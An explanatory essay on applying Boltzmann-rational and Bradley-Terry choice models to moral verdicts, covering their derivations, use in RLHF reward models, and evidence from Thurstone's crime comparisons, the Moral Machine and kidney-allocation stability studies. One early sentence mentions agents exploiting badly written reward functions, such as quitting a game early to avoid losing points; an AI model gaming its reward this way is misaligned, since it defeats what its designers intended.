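# Boltzmann-rational models of moral verdicts

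## How reward learners turn human choices into evidence

A Boltzmann-rational model describes a person who usually chooses the best available option but sometimes makes mistakes. It gives each option a probability that increases with the option's value, and a single number, the rationality coefficient β, sets how steeply. The model is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, who used a formula of the same form in statistical physics to describe how molecules spread over energy levels. Psychologists and economists have long used versions of it to predict choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use it to infer people's values from their choices, which they call reward learning.

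Most of the choices that reward-learning researchers study concern routes, robot movements or the wording of a chatbot's answer. But someone who gives a moral verdict, such as "that was wrong" or that one patient should get the kidney ahead of another, is also picking one answer out of a few. The same formula could therefore take a verdict as input and produce an estimate of what is morally better, plus a number that seems to measure how good the judge is. Whether we can trust either result depends largely on what the formula assumes about mistakes. Those assumptions are easier to see in ordinary choices, for which researchers developed the formula.

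A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better, and a learning system looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Writing such a function by hand is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city, and collects cases of systems that exploited a badly written function, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Inferring the function from behaviour avoids some of these problems. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A traveller who takes a longer, flatter road, for example, provides evidence about how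 much they want to avoid hills without having to state it. Recommendations based on the estimate improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Many kinds of behaviour besides taking a route can count as choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a person who switches off a robot is choosing that over leaving it running. To learn from this choice, the learner needs a grounding, a rule that links a piece of feedback to the behaviour it refers to. This rule is fairly clear for the off switch but much less clear for a verdict such as "that was wrong".

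### The formula

Suppose a person chooses from a set of options, and option c has value r(c). The Boltzmann formula is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Each option gets a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. With only two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by A's weight leaves

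P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) = σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is the value gap, r(A) − r(B), and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. Only the gap affects the choice, so adding 100 to both values changes nothing.

The rationality coefficient β stretches or flattens the curve. The table gives the probability that a person picks the better option.

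| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option, whatever is at stake. At β = 1, the person picks the better of two options one unit apart about three times in four. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1, however slight its advantage. Many researchers prefer to use the temperature, 1/β, which is higher when choices are noisier.

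The value β = 1, which people assume when they write the formula without a coefficient, is not special. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that multiplying every value by some number and dividing β by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. A β of 2 therefore means little until someone fixes the unit of value, and whether choices alone can fix it is a separate problem.

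### One choice as evidence

To learn from a choice, the system computes how probable that choice would have been under each hypothesis about the person's values, then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that made it more probable.

Suppose a learner is considering two hypotheses, that A is better than B by 1 or that A is worse than B by 1. It assumes β is 2 and starts with even odds. The person then chooses A, which had probability σ(2), or about 0.88, if A is better and σ(−2), or about 0.12, if A is worse. The ratio σ(2)/σ(−2) is exp(2), about 7.4, so the odds that A is better rise by that factor. The learner now puts the probability that A is better at about 0.88.

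The factor is the same whatever the learner's prior odds. If the learner had started with only a one in ten chance that A was better, the choice would have moved the odds from 1:9 to roughly 7.4:9, a probability of 0.45. The factor's size depends on β as well as on the choice. At β = 0 it is 1, and the choice provides no evidence. At β = 10 it is about 22,000, and a single choice makes the learner nearly certain. A learner that overestimates the chooser's reliability will therefore draw very strong conclusions from little evidence.

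A single choice gives some evidence about which option is better but almost none about how much better. With β at 2, if the two hypotheses were gaps of 1 and 3, both in A's favour, a choice of A would have probability 0.88 under one and 0.998 under the other, too close to tell them apart. The learner can estimate the size of the gap only from repeated choices, by how often the person mistakenly picks the worse option. Picking A in 88 of a hundred choices suggests a gap of about 1, while picking it in 73 suggests about 0.5. If the person picks A every time, the formula sets no upper limit on the gap, so a perfectly consistent chooser reveals only a ranking, which Jeon and colleagues write as a set of inequalities.

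That makes the noise model unusually important, since an error in it becomes an error in the inferred values.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible and is still one stage in training language models, uses the same arithmetic. People see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the logistic function σ of the score difference matches people's choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) reports that most preference tuning of language models uses this two-option formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model. For each marked pair, the training procedure penalises the network by −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer). The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the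 rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Boltzmann formula as the standard model of human decisions in this field, and notes that developers usually treat β as a constant, the same for every annotator and every question.

### Where the formula comes from

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the two-option version to a 1928 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model independently in 1952. It now has many derivations, which rest on different ideas of what a mistake is.

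In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom under which removing an option from a menu leaves the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged. If someone choosing among three dishes takes A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent, then without C they must take A 67 percent of the time and B 33 percent, which keeps A's two-to-one odds over B. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anyone who satisfies it chooses as if each option had a fixed positive weight and a probability of being chosen proportional to that weight.

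*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robots, makes explicit that the exponential is an assumption added to Luce's axiom, which does not specify how an option's weight depends on its value. Pitis justifies the exponential by assuming that the odds between two options depend only on their value gap. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, so adding gaps must multiply odds, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. This argument needs at least three options, because with two, any increasing function of the gap will do. It therefore cannot justify the logistic curve for a judge who may answer only "wrong" or "acceptable".

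The axiom also has a well-known weakness. Pitis imagines eleven equally good answers to a question, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The formula predicts that people will choose one of the paraphrases 91 percent of the time, merely because there are ten of them.

Random-utility models assume that a person perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. Louis Thurstone proposed this in 1927 with bell-curve disturbances. If the disturbances instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random draws, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann, and the spread of the disturbances is the temperature. Hamilton and colleagues report that the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models usually fit data about equally well, so the choice of distribution matters little in practice.

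The meaning of the disturbance matters more. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust present it, the chooser knows the disturbance and the researcher does not. For example, a driver might take the slow road because a friend lives on it. This is not a mistake, but it looks like noise to a researcher who doesn't know about the friend. A low β can thus mean that the chooser is careless, or that the chooser is careful but the data omit their reasons. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a moral case summarized in three sentences leaves out many reasons.

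Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula without making claims about psychology. They borrow Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for a good enough option when finding the best would take too much time or effort. They model such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average, so the modeller picks the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, to avoid adding other assumptions. A standard result shows that this pattern follows the Boltzmann formula, with exactly one β for each ε.

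With two options worth 1 and 0, the average shortfall is the probability of picking the worse one. Choosing at random gives a shortfall of 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0. A shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.12 to β = 2, and β goes to infinity as the shortfall approaches 0. A shortfall above 0.5 gives a negative β, which means the person tends to choose the worse option.

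The entropy argument for the Boltzmann formula is a sound account of what to assume when one knows only the average shortfall, but a weaker account of how satisficing people choose. Someone who picks at random among all the options above a certain standard, and never picks one below it, is satisficing in Simon's sense but does not follow the formula. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted whether entropy arguments belonged in the study of choice at all.

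Pitis takes the agreement between so many derivations as evidence that the formula has structural importance. That seems right for designing an artificial agent, but the agreement is weaker evidence that the formula describes people. Each derivation has its own premise about the chooser, and researchers still need to check whether human judges meet any of them.

### What the formula assumes about mistakes

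However it is derived, the two-option formula assumes that mistakes become less likely as the gap in reward between the options grows, and that they are symmetric and independent.

These models assume that people confuse options that are close in value and seldom confuse options that are far apart. Kaufmann and colleagues list among the minimal conditions for any model of this family that the probability of choosing the better option rises with the gap in value. The Boltzmann model is stricter because the error rate depends only on the gap, so two pairs of options with the same gap must produce the same error rate, even if one pair is familiar and the other bewildering.

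The other condition, symmetry, means that a gap of a given size produces as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. If a person wrongly prefers B 12 percent of the time when A is better by 1, they also wrongly prefer A 12 percent of the time when B is better by 1. For verdicts, this means a judge condemns an act just above the threshold of acceptability exactly as often as they excuse an act equally far below it, so a judge who leans towards condemning in every case violates the condition.

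Independence means that, once the values are fixed, a mistake in one response makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. Jeon and colleagues state this as a condition for combining feedback, and it lets a learner multiply the probabilities of several responses. In the example above, one choice of A moved the odds by a factor of 7.4, and ten choices of A would move them by exp(20), or about 485 million. If those ten choices came from ten people who had all read the same misleading report, the learner would still count them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

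## What a moral verdict would be a noisy report of

The derivations of the Boltzmann formula describe someone who gets what they choose. For example, a traveller who picks the slower road arrives later. Someone who gives a moral verdict doesn't receive an outcome by choosing it. Saying that a sea captain did wrong in 1850 by abandoning his passengers does not change what happened to them.

This breaks the maximum-entropy derivation, which starts from a chooser whose average reward falls short of the best available by a certain amount. If "wrong" and "acceptable" bring the judge the same reward, every pattern of answers has the same average reward, and the most spread-out pattern gives each answer half the time. Taken literally, the derivation predicts that people give moral verdicts at random.

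One repair is to assume that the judge wants to be right. But if a right answer is always worth 1 to the judge and a wrong answer 0, the judge gives the right verdict with probability σ(β) in every case. A judge who gets white lies wrong 12 percent of the time would get murders wrong 12 percent of the time too. For mistakes to become rarer as the value gap grows, the judge has to care about accuracy in proportion to the gap. Jurors may well do this, since a mistake about a murder matters more than a mistake about a parking offence. It is less plausible for someone filling in a questionnaire about imaginary people. Either way, β would measure how hard the judge tries.

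### Noisy perception

The random-utility account, in which people pick whatever looks best at the moment, suits judges better because it doesn't involve reward. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) illustrates it with samples of handwriting. A person's impression of how good a sample is varies from one look to the next. The most common impression sets the sample's place on the scale. The spread around it, which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion, measures how ambiguous the sample is.

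The difference between two fluctuating impressions also fluctuates. If the two have spreads s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the spread of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

In the simplest version, which Thurstone labelled Case V, the spreads are equal and the impressions uncorrelated, so the difference has a spread of about 1.41 × s. The probability of picking A is then the share of a bell curve that lies above zero when the curve is centred on the value gap:

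P(A) = Φ(Δ / (1.41 × s))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point.

Thurstone's formula is very close to the Boltzmann formula. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that Luce's 1959 book contained a table showing nearly identical predictions for pairs. As a rule of thumb, β is about 1.2 divided by s. When s and the gap are both 1, Thurstone's formula gives 0.76 and the Boltzmann formula gives 0.77.

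In a model of choices, β describes how reliably a person pursues what is better, but in a model of verdicts it describes how finely they can tell better from worse. Someone who steals while knowing perfectly well that stealing is wrong can tell the difference but doesn't act on it. A learner therefore can't simply apply a β estimated from someone's actions to that person's verdicts.

Thurstone applied the idea to moral matters almost immediately. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each pair. About 75 percent thought forgery more serious than bootlegging. From such percentages he worked out a position and a spread for each offence, then checked whether these numbers reproduced the percentages.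 Seduction, for example, had position 2.273 and spread 0.438, and forgery had position 1.562 and spread 0.613. The gap of 0.711 divided by the combined spread of 0.75 is 0.94, which predicts that 83 percent would call seduction worse, and 82 percent did.

Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. The fit is still respectable, since the model used nineteen positions and nineteen spreads to account for 171 percentages. It is evidence that a group's verdicts on crimes can behave like noisy readings of a single scale, but weaker evidence about any one judge. Each student saw each pair once, and Thurstone treated the 266 students as one person answering 266 times, an assumption he called a weak point. The spreads therefore mix variation within each student's judgments with disagreement between students.

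### Three kinds of verdict

The students' verdicts were comparative. For these, the formula keeps its old shape, with V(a) standing for the moral value of act a:

P(judge says a is better than b) = σ(β × (V(a) − V(b)))

A binary verdict such as "that was wrong" is harder, because it names only one act and the formula needs two values to subtract. Jeon and colleagues faced the same difficulty with reward and punishment, where a person gives a robot +1 or −1 for what it has just done. They cite studies in which people rewarded and punished robots according to how well they performed relative to expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground +1 in what the robot did and −1 in what the person expected it to do. Punishing the robot counts as preferring the expected behaviour:

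P(+1) = σ(β × (r(actual behaviour) − r(expected behaviour)))

Applied to verdicts, this means that "that was wrong" compares the act with something else the person could have done. That seems right, but "expected" is ambiguous. People expect a notorious liar to lie, and they call the lie wrong all the same, so the comparison has to be with what the judge demands of people and not with what the judge predicts. The formula also gives a robot that does exactly what was expected an even chance of punishment. A shop assistant who hands over the correct change has done exactly what the customer expected, and nobody condemns shop assistants half the time for that. The comparison point for verdicts must lie below ordinary decent conduct, at the borderline between acceptable and wrong. This is the threshold, τ:

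P(acceptable) = σ(β × (V(a) − τ))

Thurstone's model leads to the same formula. The judge's impression of the act fluctuates, and the judge says "acceptable" when it is above τ. An act exactly at the threshold gets "acceptable" half the time, and an act one unit below it, judged with β = 2, gets "acceptable" 12 percent of the time. The model also covers a verdict that an act is required, if we read it as the verdict that not doing the act would be wrong.

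The threshold may depend on the case. Most people would condemn a doctor who drives past a road accident more readily than a passer-by with no medical training. A model can represent this by raising τ for doctors or by lowering the value of driving past when a doctor does it. Verdicts can't show which is correct, because they depend only on the difference V(a) − τ. For the same reason, verdicts alone can't show whether a judge has a low threshold or tends to say "acceptable" out of habit.

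How much a learner should infer from a verdict depends heavily on the judge's threshold. Suppose an act is worth either 1 or −1, and a judge with β = 2 calls it wrong. If the judge's threshold is 0, the verdict multiplies the odds that the act is the bad one by 7.4. If the threshold is 3, the verdict multiplies those odds by only 1.02, because the judge would almost certainly have condemned the act either way. But if this strict judge calls the act acceptable, the odds that it is the good one rise by a factor of more than 50. A learner that sets every judge's threshold to 0 will therefore infer too much from a strict judge's condemnation and too little from their approval.

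The two formats can also give different values of β for the same person. Thurstone pointed out that a comparison involves two errors of observation, one for each item. A binary verdict involves only one if the judge's threshold is fixed. With the same clarity of perception, β would then be about 1.7/s for binary verdicts and 1.2/s for comparative ones, so the judge would look 40 percent more discerning in binary verdicts because of the format alone. If the threshold varies as much as an impression does, the difference disappears.

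Graded ratings need several thresholds, usually called cut-points. Take four ratings, "seriously wrong", "mildly wrong", "acceptable" and "admirable", separated by cut-points at −2, 0 and 2. The probability that a rating lies above a given cut-point is σ(β × (V(a) − cut-point)), and the probability of any one rating is the difference between two neighbouring results. For an act worth 0.5, this gives:

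| Rating | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mildly wrong | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Acceptable | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Admirable | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A single graded rating provides more evidence about how good or bad an act is than a single binary verdict, which provides very little. But graded ratings require the learner to estimate more numbers, and people place their cut-points differently, so one person's "mildly wrong" may be another's "seriously wrong". Asking the same people in more than one format helps. *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) had eighty students judge offences by both forced choice and graded responses. If a single scale underlies the verdicts, the same values should predict both.

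### What the value could be

None of these formulas defines V. This is hardly a problem when modelling a traveller, because the reward function describes what the traveller wants. But a moral verdict is meant to be about the act, and it could be a noisy report of at least three things.

| V(a) is | A mistaken verdict is one that | A high β means that the judge |
|---|---|---|
| How good the act really is | misses the moral truth | sees moral truth clearly |
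| The judge's own settled view of the act | departs from what the judge really thinks | applies their own view steadily |
| The community's standard | departs from what the community holds | knows and applies local norms |

β can be very different depending on which of these the verdicts are taken to report. Imagine a magistrate in a slave-owning society who approves of slavery, as most of the neighbours do, and says so every time. Relative to the magistrate's own view and the community's standard, the verdicts contain no errors and β is very large. If there are moral facts, the magistrate is wrong about them every time, and β relative to those facts is negative, if it is defined at all.

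Thurstone told his readers that he was measuring the seriousness of crimes as the students judged it, and that the students might be quite wrong by some other standard. His *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, contrasts his own law with Weber's law, which concerns how often people correctly tell apart two stimuli of measured size. Thurstone's law leaves out the size of the stimuli, so it can cover things that nobody can measure physically, but it has no objective test of a correct answer. Its percentages are "merely proportions of similar judgments". A β fitted to verdicts alone therefore measures agreement, between judges or between one judge's answers on different occasions. Calling it accuracy requires a further argument that the answers centre on the truth.

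The easiest reading to defend is that a verdict is a noisy report of the judge's own settled view, but "settled" could mean either the judge's average answer, which is what Thurstone's modal impression amounts to, or the answer the judge would give after careful thought. Someone who always objects to organ donation at first, but would drop the objection after an hour's reflection, has a different settled view under each definition. The judge may also have no stored view. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as the need arises. If verdicts work the same way, a judge might answer the same question differently because different reasons came to mind, rather than because of noise in reporting a stored view.

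On the community reading, the model discounts every dissenting verdict as an error. That may be acceptable for a system that has to learn local etiquette, but it is a poor way to treat the first people to object to slavery.

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism* divides the possible views about the nature of ethics into five, which have different implications for V. Naturalists and intuitionists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so V can be the truth. Subjectivists think moral claims are about the attitudes of a person or a society, so V is the judge's view or the community's standard. Nihilists think there are no moral facts, so V can only be a description of the judge. Non-cognitivists deny that verdicts are reports.

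### Intuitions as data

The most ambitious use of the model takes V to be the moral truth and verdicts to be measurements of it. Beckstead (2013), in a doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future, defends this view of moral philosophy. He starts from the problem of fitting a curve to scattered scientific measurements. A curve that passes through every point will usually predict badly because it fits the measurement errors too, but a curve that ignores the points is also useless. The Bayesian solution is to consider hypotheses about the curve together with hypotheses about the errors, and to ask how probable the measurements would be under each combination. Beckstead maintains that this applies literally to ethics, with moral theories as the curves, intuitions about cases and principles as the points, and the causes of mistaken intuitions as the error process.

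So the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should rely on what we believed beforehand, including any preference for simple theories. Beckstead imagines a counterexample to a moral theory that comes from a source which is right 60 percent of the time. This limits the theory's probability to 40 percent only if the counterexample is all the evidence there is. In the Boltzmann formula, a 60 percent success rate corresponds to βΔ of about 0.41 and multiplies the odds against the theory by 1.5. If the odds were nine to one in the theory's favor beforehand, they are now six to one, a probability of 86 percent.

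One objection is that moral philosophy relies on reasoning, not observation, so the methods of empirical science don't apply. Beckstead replies with an example from mathematics. Suppose we cannot prove that every differentiable function is continuous, but we have an imperfect test for each property and can try it on many functions. After a run of successes, our confidence in the claim should depend on how often the tests give wrong results and how plausible the claim was to begin with. Mathematics is as far from empirical science as any subject, yet it makes sense there to treat the results of a fallible procedure as data. I think most readers would agree that this reply works when there is a truth the procedure can get wrong. The example doesn't show whether moral intuition is such a procedure.

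Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, tries to answer this question by treating intuitions as a way of knowing moral facts, much as observations are a way of knowing physical ones. An intuition in his sense is how something seems when we consider it intellectually, before any reasoning. Unlike an emotion or a feeling of dislike, it has a content that can be true or false. He admits that the comparison is incomplete. Our senses are reliable because physical objects act on them, but the explanation of whatever reliability intuition has is more controversial. This gap is serious for the Boltzmann model, because that explanation would also be the reason to think that verdicts become more reliable as moral differences get bigger.

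Even if intuitions do track moral facts, the model also needs their errors to average out. Beckstead describes two compasses. One points north on average and is equally likely to be off in either direction, so anyone who watches it for long enough will find north. The other varies around a single reading of the first, so it gives some indication of north, but no amount of watching will correct its error. The Boltzmann formula describes the first compass. Beckstead and Huemer both believe that moral intuition is more like the second, and Huemer lists evolution, culture, self-interest and emotion as sources of bias, each of which favours particular answers.

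Huemer is more hopeful than this suggests. Suppose six people witness a robbery, and a detective interviews them separately. Two report the same licence plate and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, yet the detective can be fairly sure of the plate that two of them reported, because two people would hardly ever make the same mistake. In the same way, he argues, the largest set of intuitions that fit together may be right even if most intuitions are wrong. The argument is much weaker for a single binary verdict, because "was it acceptable?" has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken judges will always agree. Agreement is strong evidence only when a simple principle accounts for verdicts on many different cases.

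### Verdicts that are not reports

A non-cognitivist would deny that verdicts are reports. On this view, someone who says "that was wrong" is expressing disapproval, roughly as they might by groaning, and isn't reporting anything they could be mistaken about. Huemer disagrees, because he holds that intuitions have contents that can be true or false. If the non-cognitivist is right, the model fits the verdicts just as well, but V becomes the strength of the judge's approval and β becomes how steadily the judge expresses it. β then no longer measures discernment, because there is no moral truth for the judge to discern.

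People also use verdicts to change behaviour. A parent who tells a small child that taking a biscuit was "very wrong" probably doesn't think so, but wants the biscuits left alone. The speaker does gain something from this verdict if it changes what the child does next, so the reward-based formula applies again, with β as pursuit. A learner that mistakes the verdict for a report will conclude that taking a biscuit is very wrong. Jeon and colleagues' treatment of language offers a partial remedy. They treat an instruction as a choice among the things the speaker might have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said that. Similarly, the learner can ask why the judge said "wrong" and not "a bit careless" or "monstrous", and what each would have achieved. To do this, it needs a model of the speaker's purposes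 as well as their values.

Some moral views are also hard to put on a single scale. A judge who holds that lying is always wrong is no more certain that large lies are wrong than that small ones are. The model can copy this judge by putting all lies far below the threshold, but then V just restates the rule. Strict priorities are harder to fit. Beckstead mentions philosophers who reject utilitarianism because they think that no number of headaches could be worse than one death. Putting this view on one scale requires the total badness of headaches to approach a limit, so that even a billion of them remain less bad than a death. But then a billion headaches can be only slightly worse than a million, and the formula predicts that the judge will be close to guessing which is worse, even though anyone could tell that a billion is.

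A different objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that numerical utilities leave no room for values that people cannot weigh against each other. Suppose a judge is torn over whether a kidney should go to a young parent or to the patient who has waited longest, and answers each way half the time. On a single scale, the two options must then have the same value. Now suppose the transplant would give the parent one more month of life than before. The judge will always prefer this to the original option of giving the parent the kidney, so βΔ for that month is large. The formula therefore predicts that the judge will now nearly always choose the parent, but most people would still be torn.

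That result would count against a fixed β but not necessarily against noisy perception. In Thurstone's full formula, the spread of the difference between two impressions shrinks as their correlation r rises. Two versions of the same case produce almost the same impression, with almost the same error, so a judge can detect a tiny difference between them while remaining unsure how either compares with a very different case. The verdicts on the kidney could therefore come from values that can't be compared on any scale, or from values on one scale that are hard to judge across unlike cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing values by several numbers or by an interval, which would let a model leave some pairs unranked.

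### Two models of moral verdicts

Despite these difficulties, researchers have used the Boltzmann formula for moral verdicts, so far mostly taking V to be the judge's own values. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how children could learn a moral outlook from a few examples of what adults do and say. They describe an outlook as a set of weights on six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everybody, for people who return favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The weights determine how much a person values another's welfare, and the Boltzmann formula turns these values into behaviour.

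For example, suppose someone puts weight 0.5 on self, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people, and can give up one unit of welfare so that another person gains four. In the model, their own loss counts for 0.5 × 1, and the other person's gain counts for 0.5 × 4 times the sum of the weights that apply to that person. A cousin is both kin and a person, so the weights sum to 0.5, the gain counts for 1, and the sacrifice is worth 0.5 overall. For a stranger only the 0.2 applies, so the gain counts for 0.4 and the sacrifice is worth −0.1. With β = 2, they help the cousin 73 percent of the time and the stranger 45 percent of the time.

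A learner who sees many such decisions can infer the weights. The learner also assumes that each person's weights vary around their group's norm, so watching one member gives evidence about the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of twenty agents, where the learner mostly saw the behaviour of its own kin and group. It soon inferred their weights but was still unsure about outsiders' weights after two thousand observations.

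The simulation generates behaviour from the same formula that the inference assumes, so it shows that the inference works if people follow the formula but provides no evidence that they do. The model also uses the same β for actions and judgments, and therefore cannot represent someone who clearly judges that everyone should give to strangers but keeps their own money out of weakness of will.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the approach to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one set of people or swerve and kill another. The answers are verdicts in the relevant sense because the respondents are not in the car. Each answer is a comparison, and the probability of choosing to swerve is σ of the value of the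 outcome if the car swerves minus its value if the car stays on course. An outcome's value is a weighted sum of features such as how many of the people in it are young, female or doctors.

This model has no separate β, so large weights could mean that a respondent has strong moral opinions or just answers very consistently. As in the earlier model, individuals' weights vary around a group norm. Kim and colleagues tested the model using data from 10,000 respondents. They fitted it to the first eight answers from each person in samples of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's remaining five answers. As the samples grew, it predicted better than three simpler versions, including one that treated each respondent in isolation. This is good evidence that weights on shared features capture structure in people's verdicts. All four versions used the logistic curve, so the result is not evidence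 for that curve in particular.

Kim and colleagues also tested more directly whether the value gap corresponds to anything the person judging experiences. They used 22,451 judgments from 1,727 respondents in the United States, thirteen each, and left out answers that took longer than two minutes. For each judgment they calculated the model's certainty, the distance between the predicted probability of swerving and one half. Respondents took longer to answer when the model was less certain, that is, when its values for the two outcomes were close. The model had no information about response times, so this suggests that people find a choice difficult when the modelled gap is small.

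The evidence is only suggestive. Kim and colleagues relate response time to certainty alone. Scenes with more characters take longer to read and may also contain more conflicting considerations, so reading time could explain some of the pattern. If the link is real, it is useful, because a learner otherwise needs repeated answers to estimate the size of a value gap. Kim and colleagues propose adding response time to the inference, so that a quick answer would count as evidence of a large gap and a slow answer as evidence of a small one.

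## Whether verdicts become more reliable as the moral difference grows

The Boltzmann formula assumes that mistakes become rarer as the value gap grows. Kim and colleagues' finding that people answer slowly when the modelled gap is small fits this assumption, but it doesn't show that they make more mistakes. A direct test would need to measure how often a judge errs and how large the gap is, and researchers can observe neither. In place of the error rate, they usually measure response stability, which is how often someone gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A judge who gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, must have been wrong once unless the two patients have equal claims.

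### The same patients, session after session

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people decide which of two patients should receive a single available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, each patient's profile listed the years of life the transplant would add, the number of elderly dependents, the years spent waiting, the hours the patient could work afterwards, and obesity level. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least half of the 600 answers.

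Boerstler and colleagues designed three of the six pairs to be easy. In one of these, the first patient would gain twenty years and the second would gain ten. The first patient also had a dependent, was less obese, and could work thirty hours a week, while the second could work none. Both had waited five years. Participants chose the first patient in 99.7 percent of their answers. In one of the hard pairs, patient A had waited longer and had a dependent, while patient B would gain ten more years and work more hours but was obese. Participants chose A in 53 percent of their answers.

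People waver more when the choice is harder, as the formula predicts. Average stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 percent on the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 percent on the hard ones. In a smaller experiment with 19 people and a different set of features, it was 99 percent or a little more on easy pairs and 90 to 95 percent on hard ones.

If we read stability as the probability of picking the better option, we can run the formula backwards. A probability p corresponds to

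βΔ = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A stability of 86 percent gives a βΔ of about 1.8, and 99 percent gives about 4.6. On this reading, the patients in the easy pairs are about two and a half times as far apart as those in the hard pairs.

These figures are only indicative, partly because the percentages average over very different people. On one hard pair, twenty participants gave the same answer every time, while four were close to an even split. Suppose half of a group never wavers and the other half is 72 percent stable. The group's average is 86 percent, which corresponds to a βΔ of 1.8, but nobody in the group has that value. βΔ is about 0.9 for the less stable half and has no upper limit for the half that never wavers.

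Stability is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer, so it can never fall below 50 percent. Someone who tosses a coin for each of twenty answers will score about 59 percent on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. Close calls therefore look a little more stable than they are. Near 100 percent, small changes in stability produce large changes in the log-odds. A stability of 99.0 percent corresponds to log-odds of 4.6 and 99.6 percent to 5.5, and a few stray answers could account for the difference.

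The judge's more common answer may also not be the better one. Measuring reliability by how often the judge gives that answer assumes that it is right. This assumption is reasonable if V is the judge's own settled view, meaning their average answer, but unwarranted otherwise.

### Why people wavered

Boerstler and colleagues considered whether people wavered on the hard pairs because they were careless or confused, rather than because the patients' claims were close. If carelessness were the cause, hurried answers should be the unstable ones, but on all three hard pairs people took longer when they gave their less usual answer. On the evenly split pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for the less usual answer and 9.1 for the usual one. Few of the changes can be slips of the finger, because the software made people confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the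 time.

The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. One easy pair differed in all five features, as every hard pair did, yet its stability was 99 percent. This matters because, in the formula, only the value gap affects the error rate.

The evenly split pair also shows why public disagreement is a poor measure of how close a case is. If all the participants had the same values and disagreed only through noise, a 53 to 47 split would mean that each person was almost equally likely to give either answer, with a stability of about 59 percent. Their actual stability was 86 percent, so most of the disagreement was between people who held different views fairly steadily. A model that takes V to be the community's standard would count nearly half the answers to this pair as errors, including those of people who never changed their minds.

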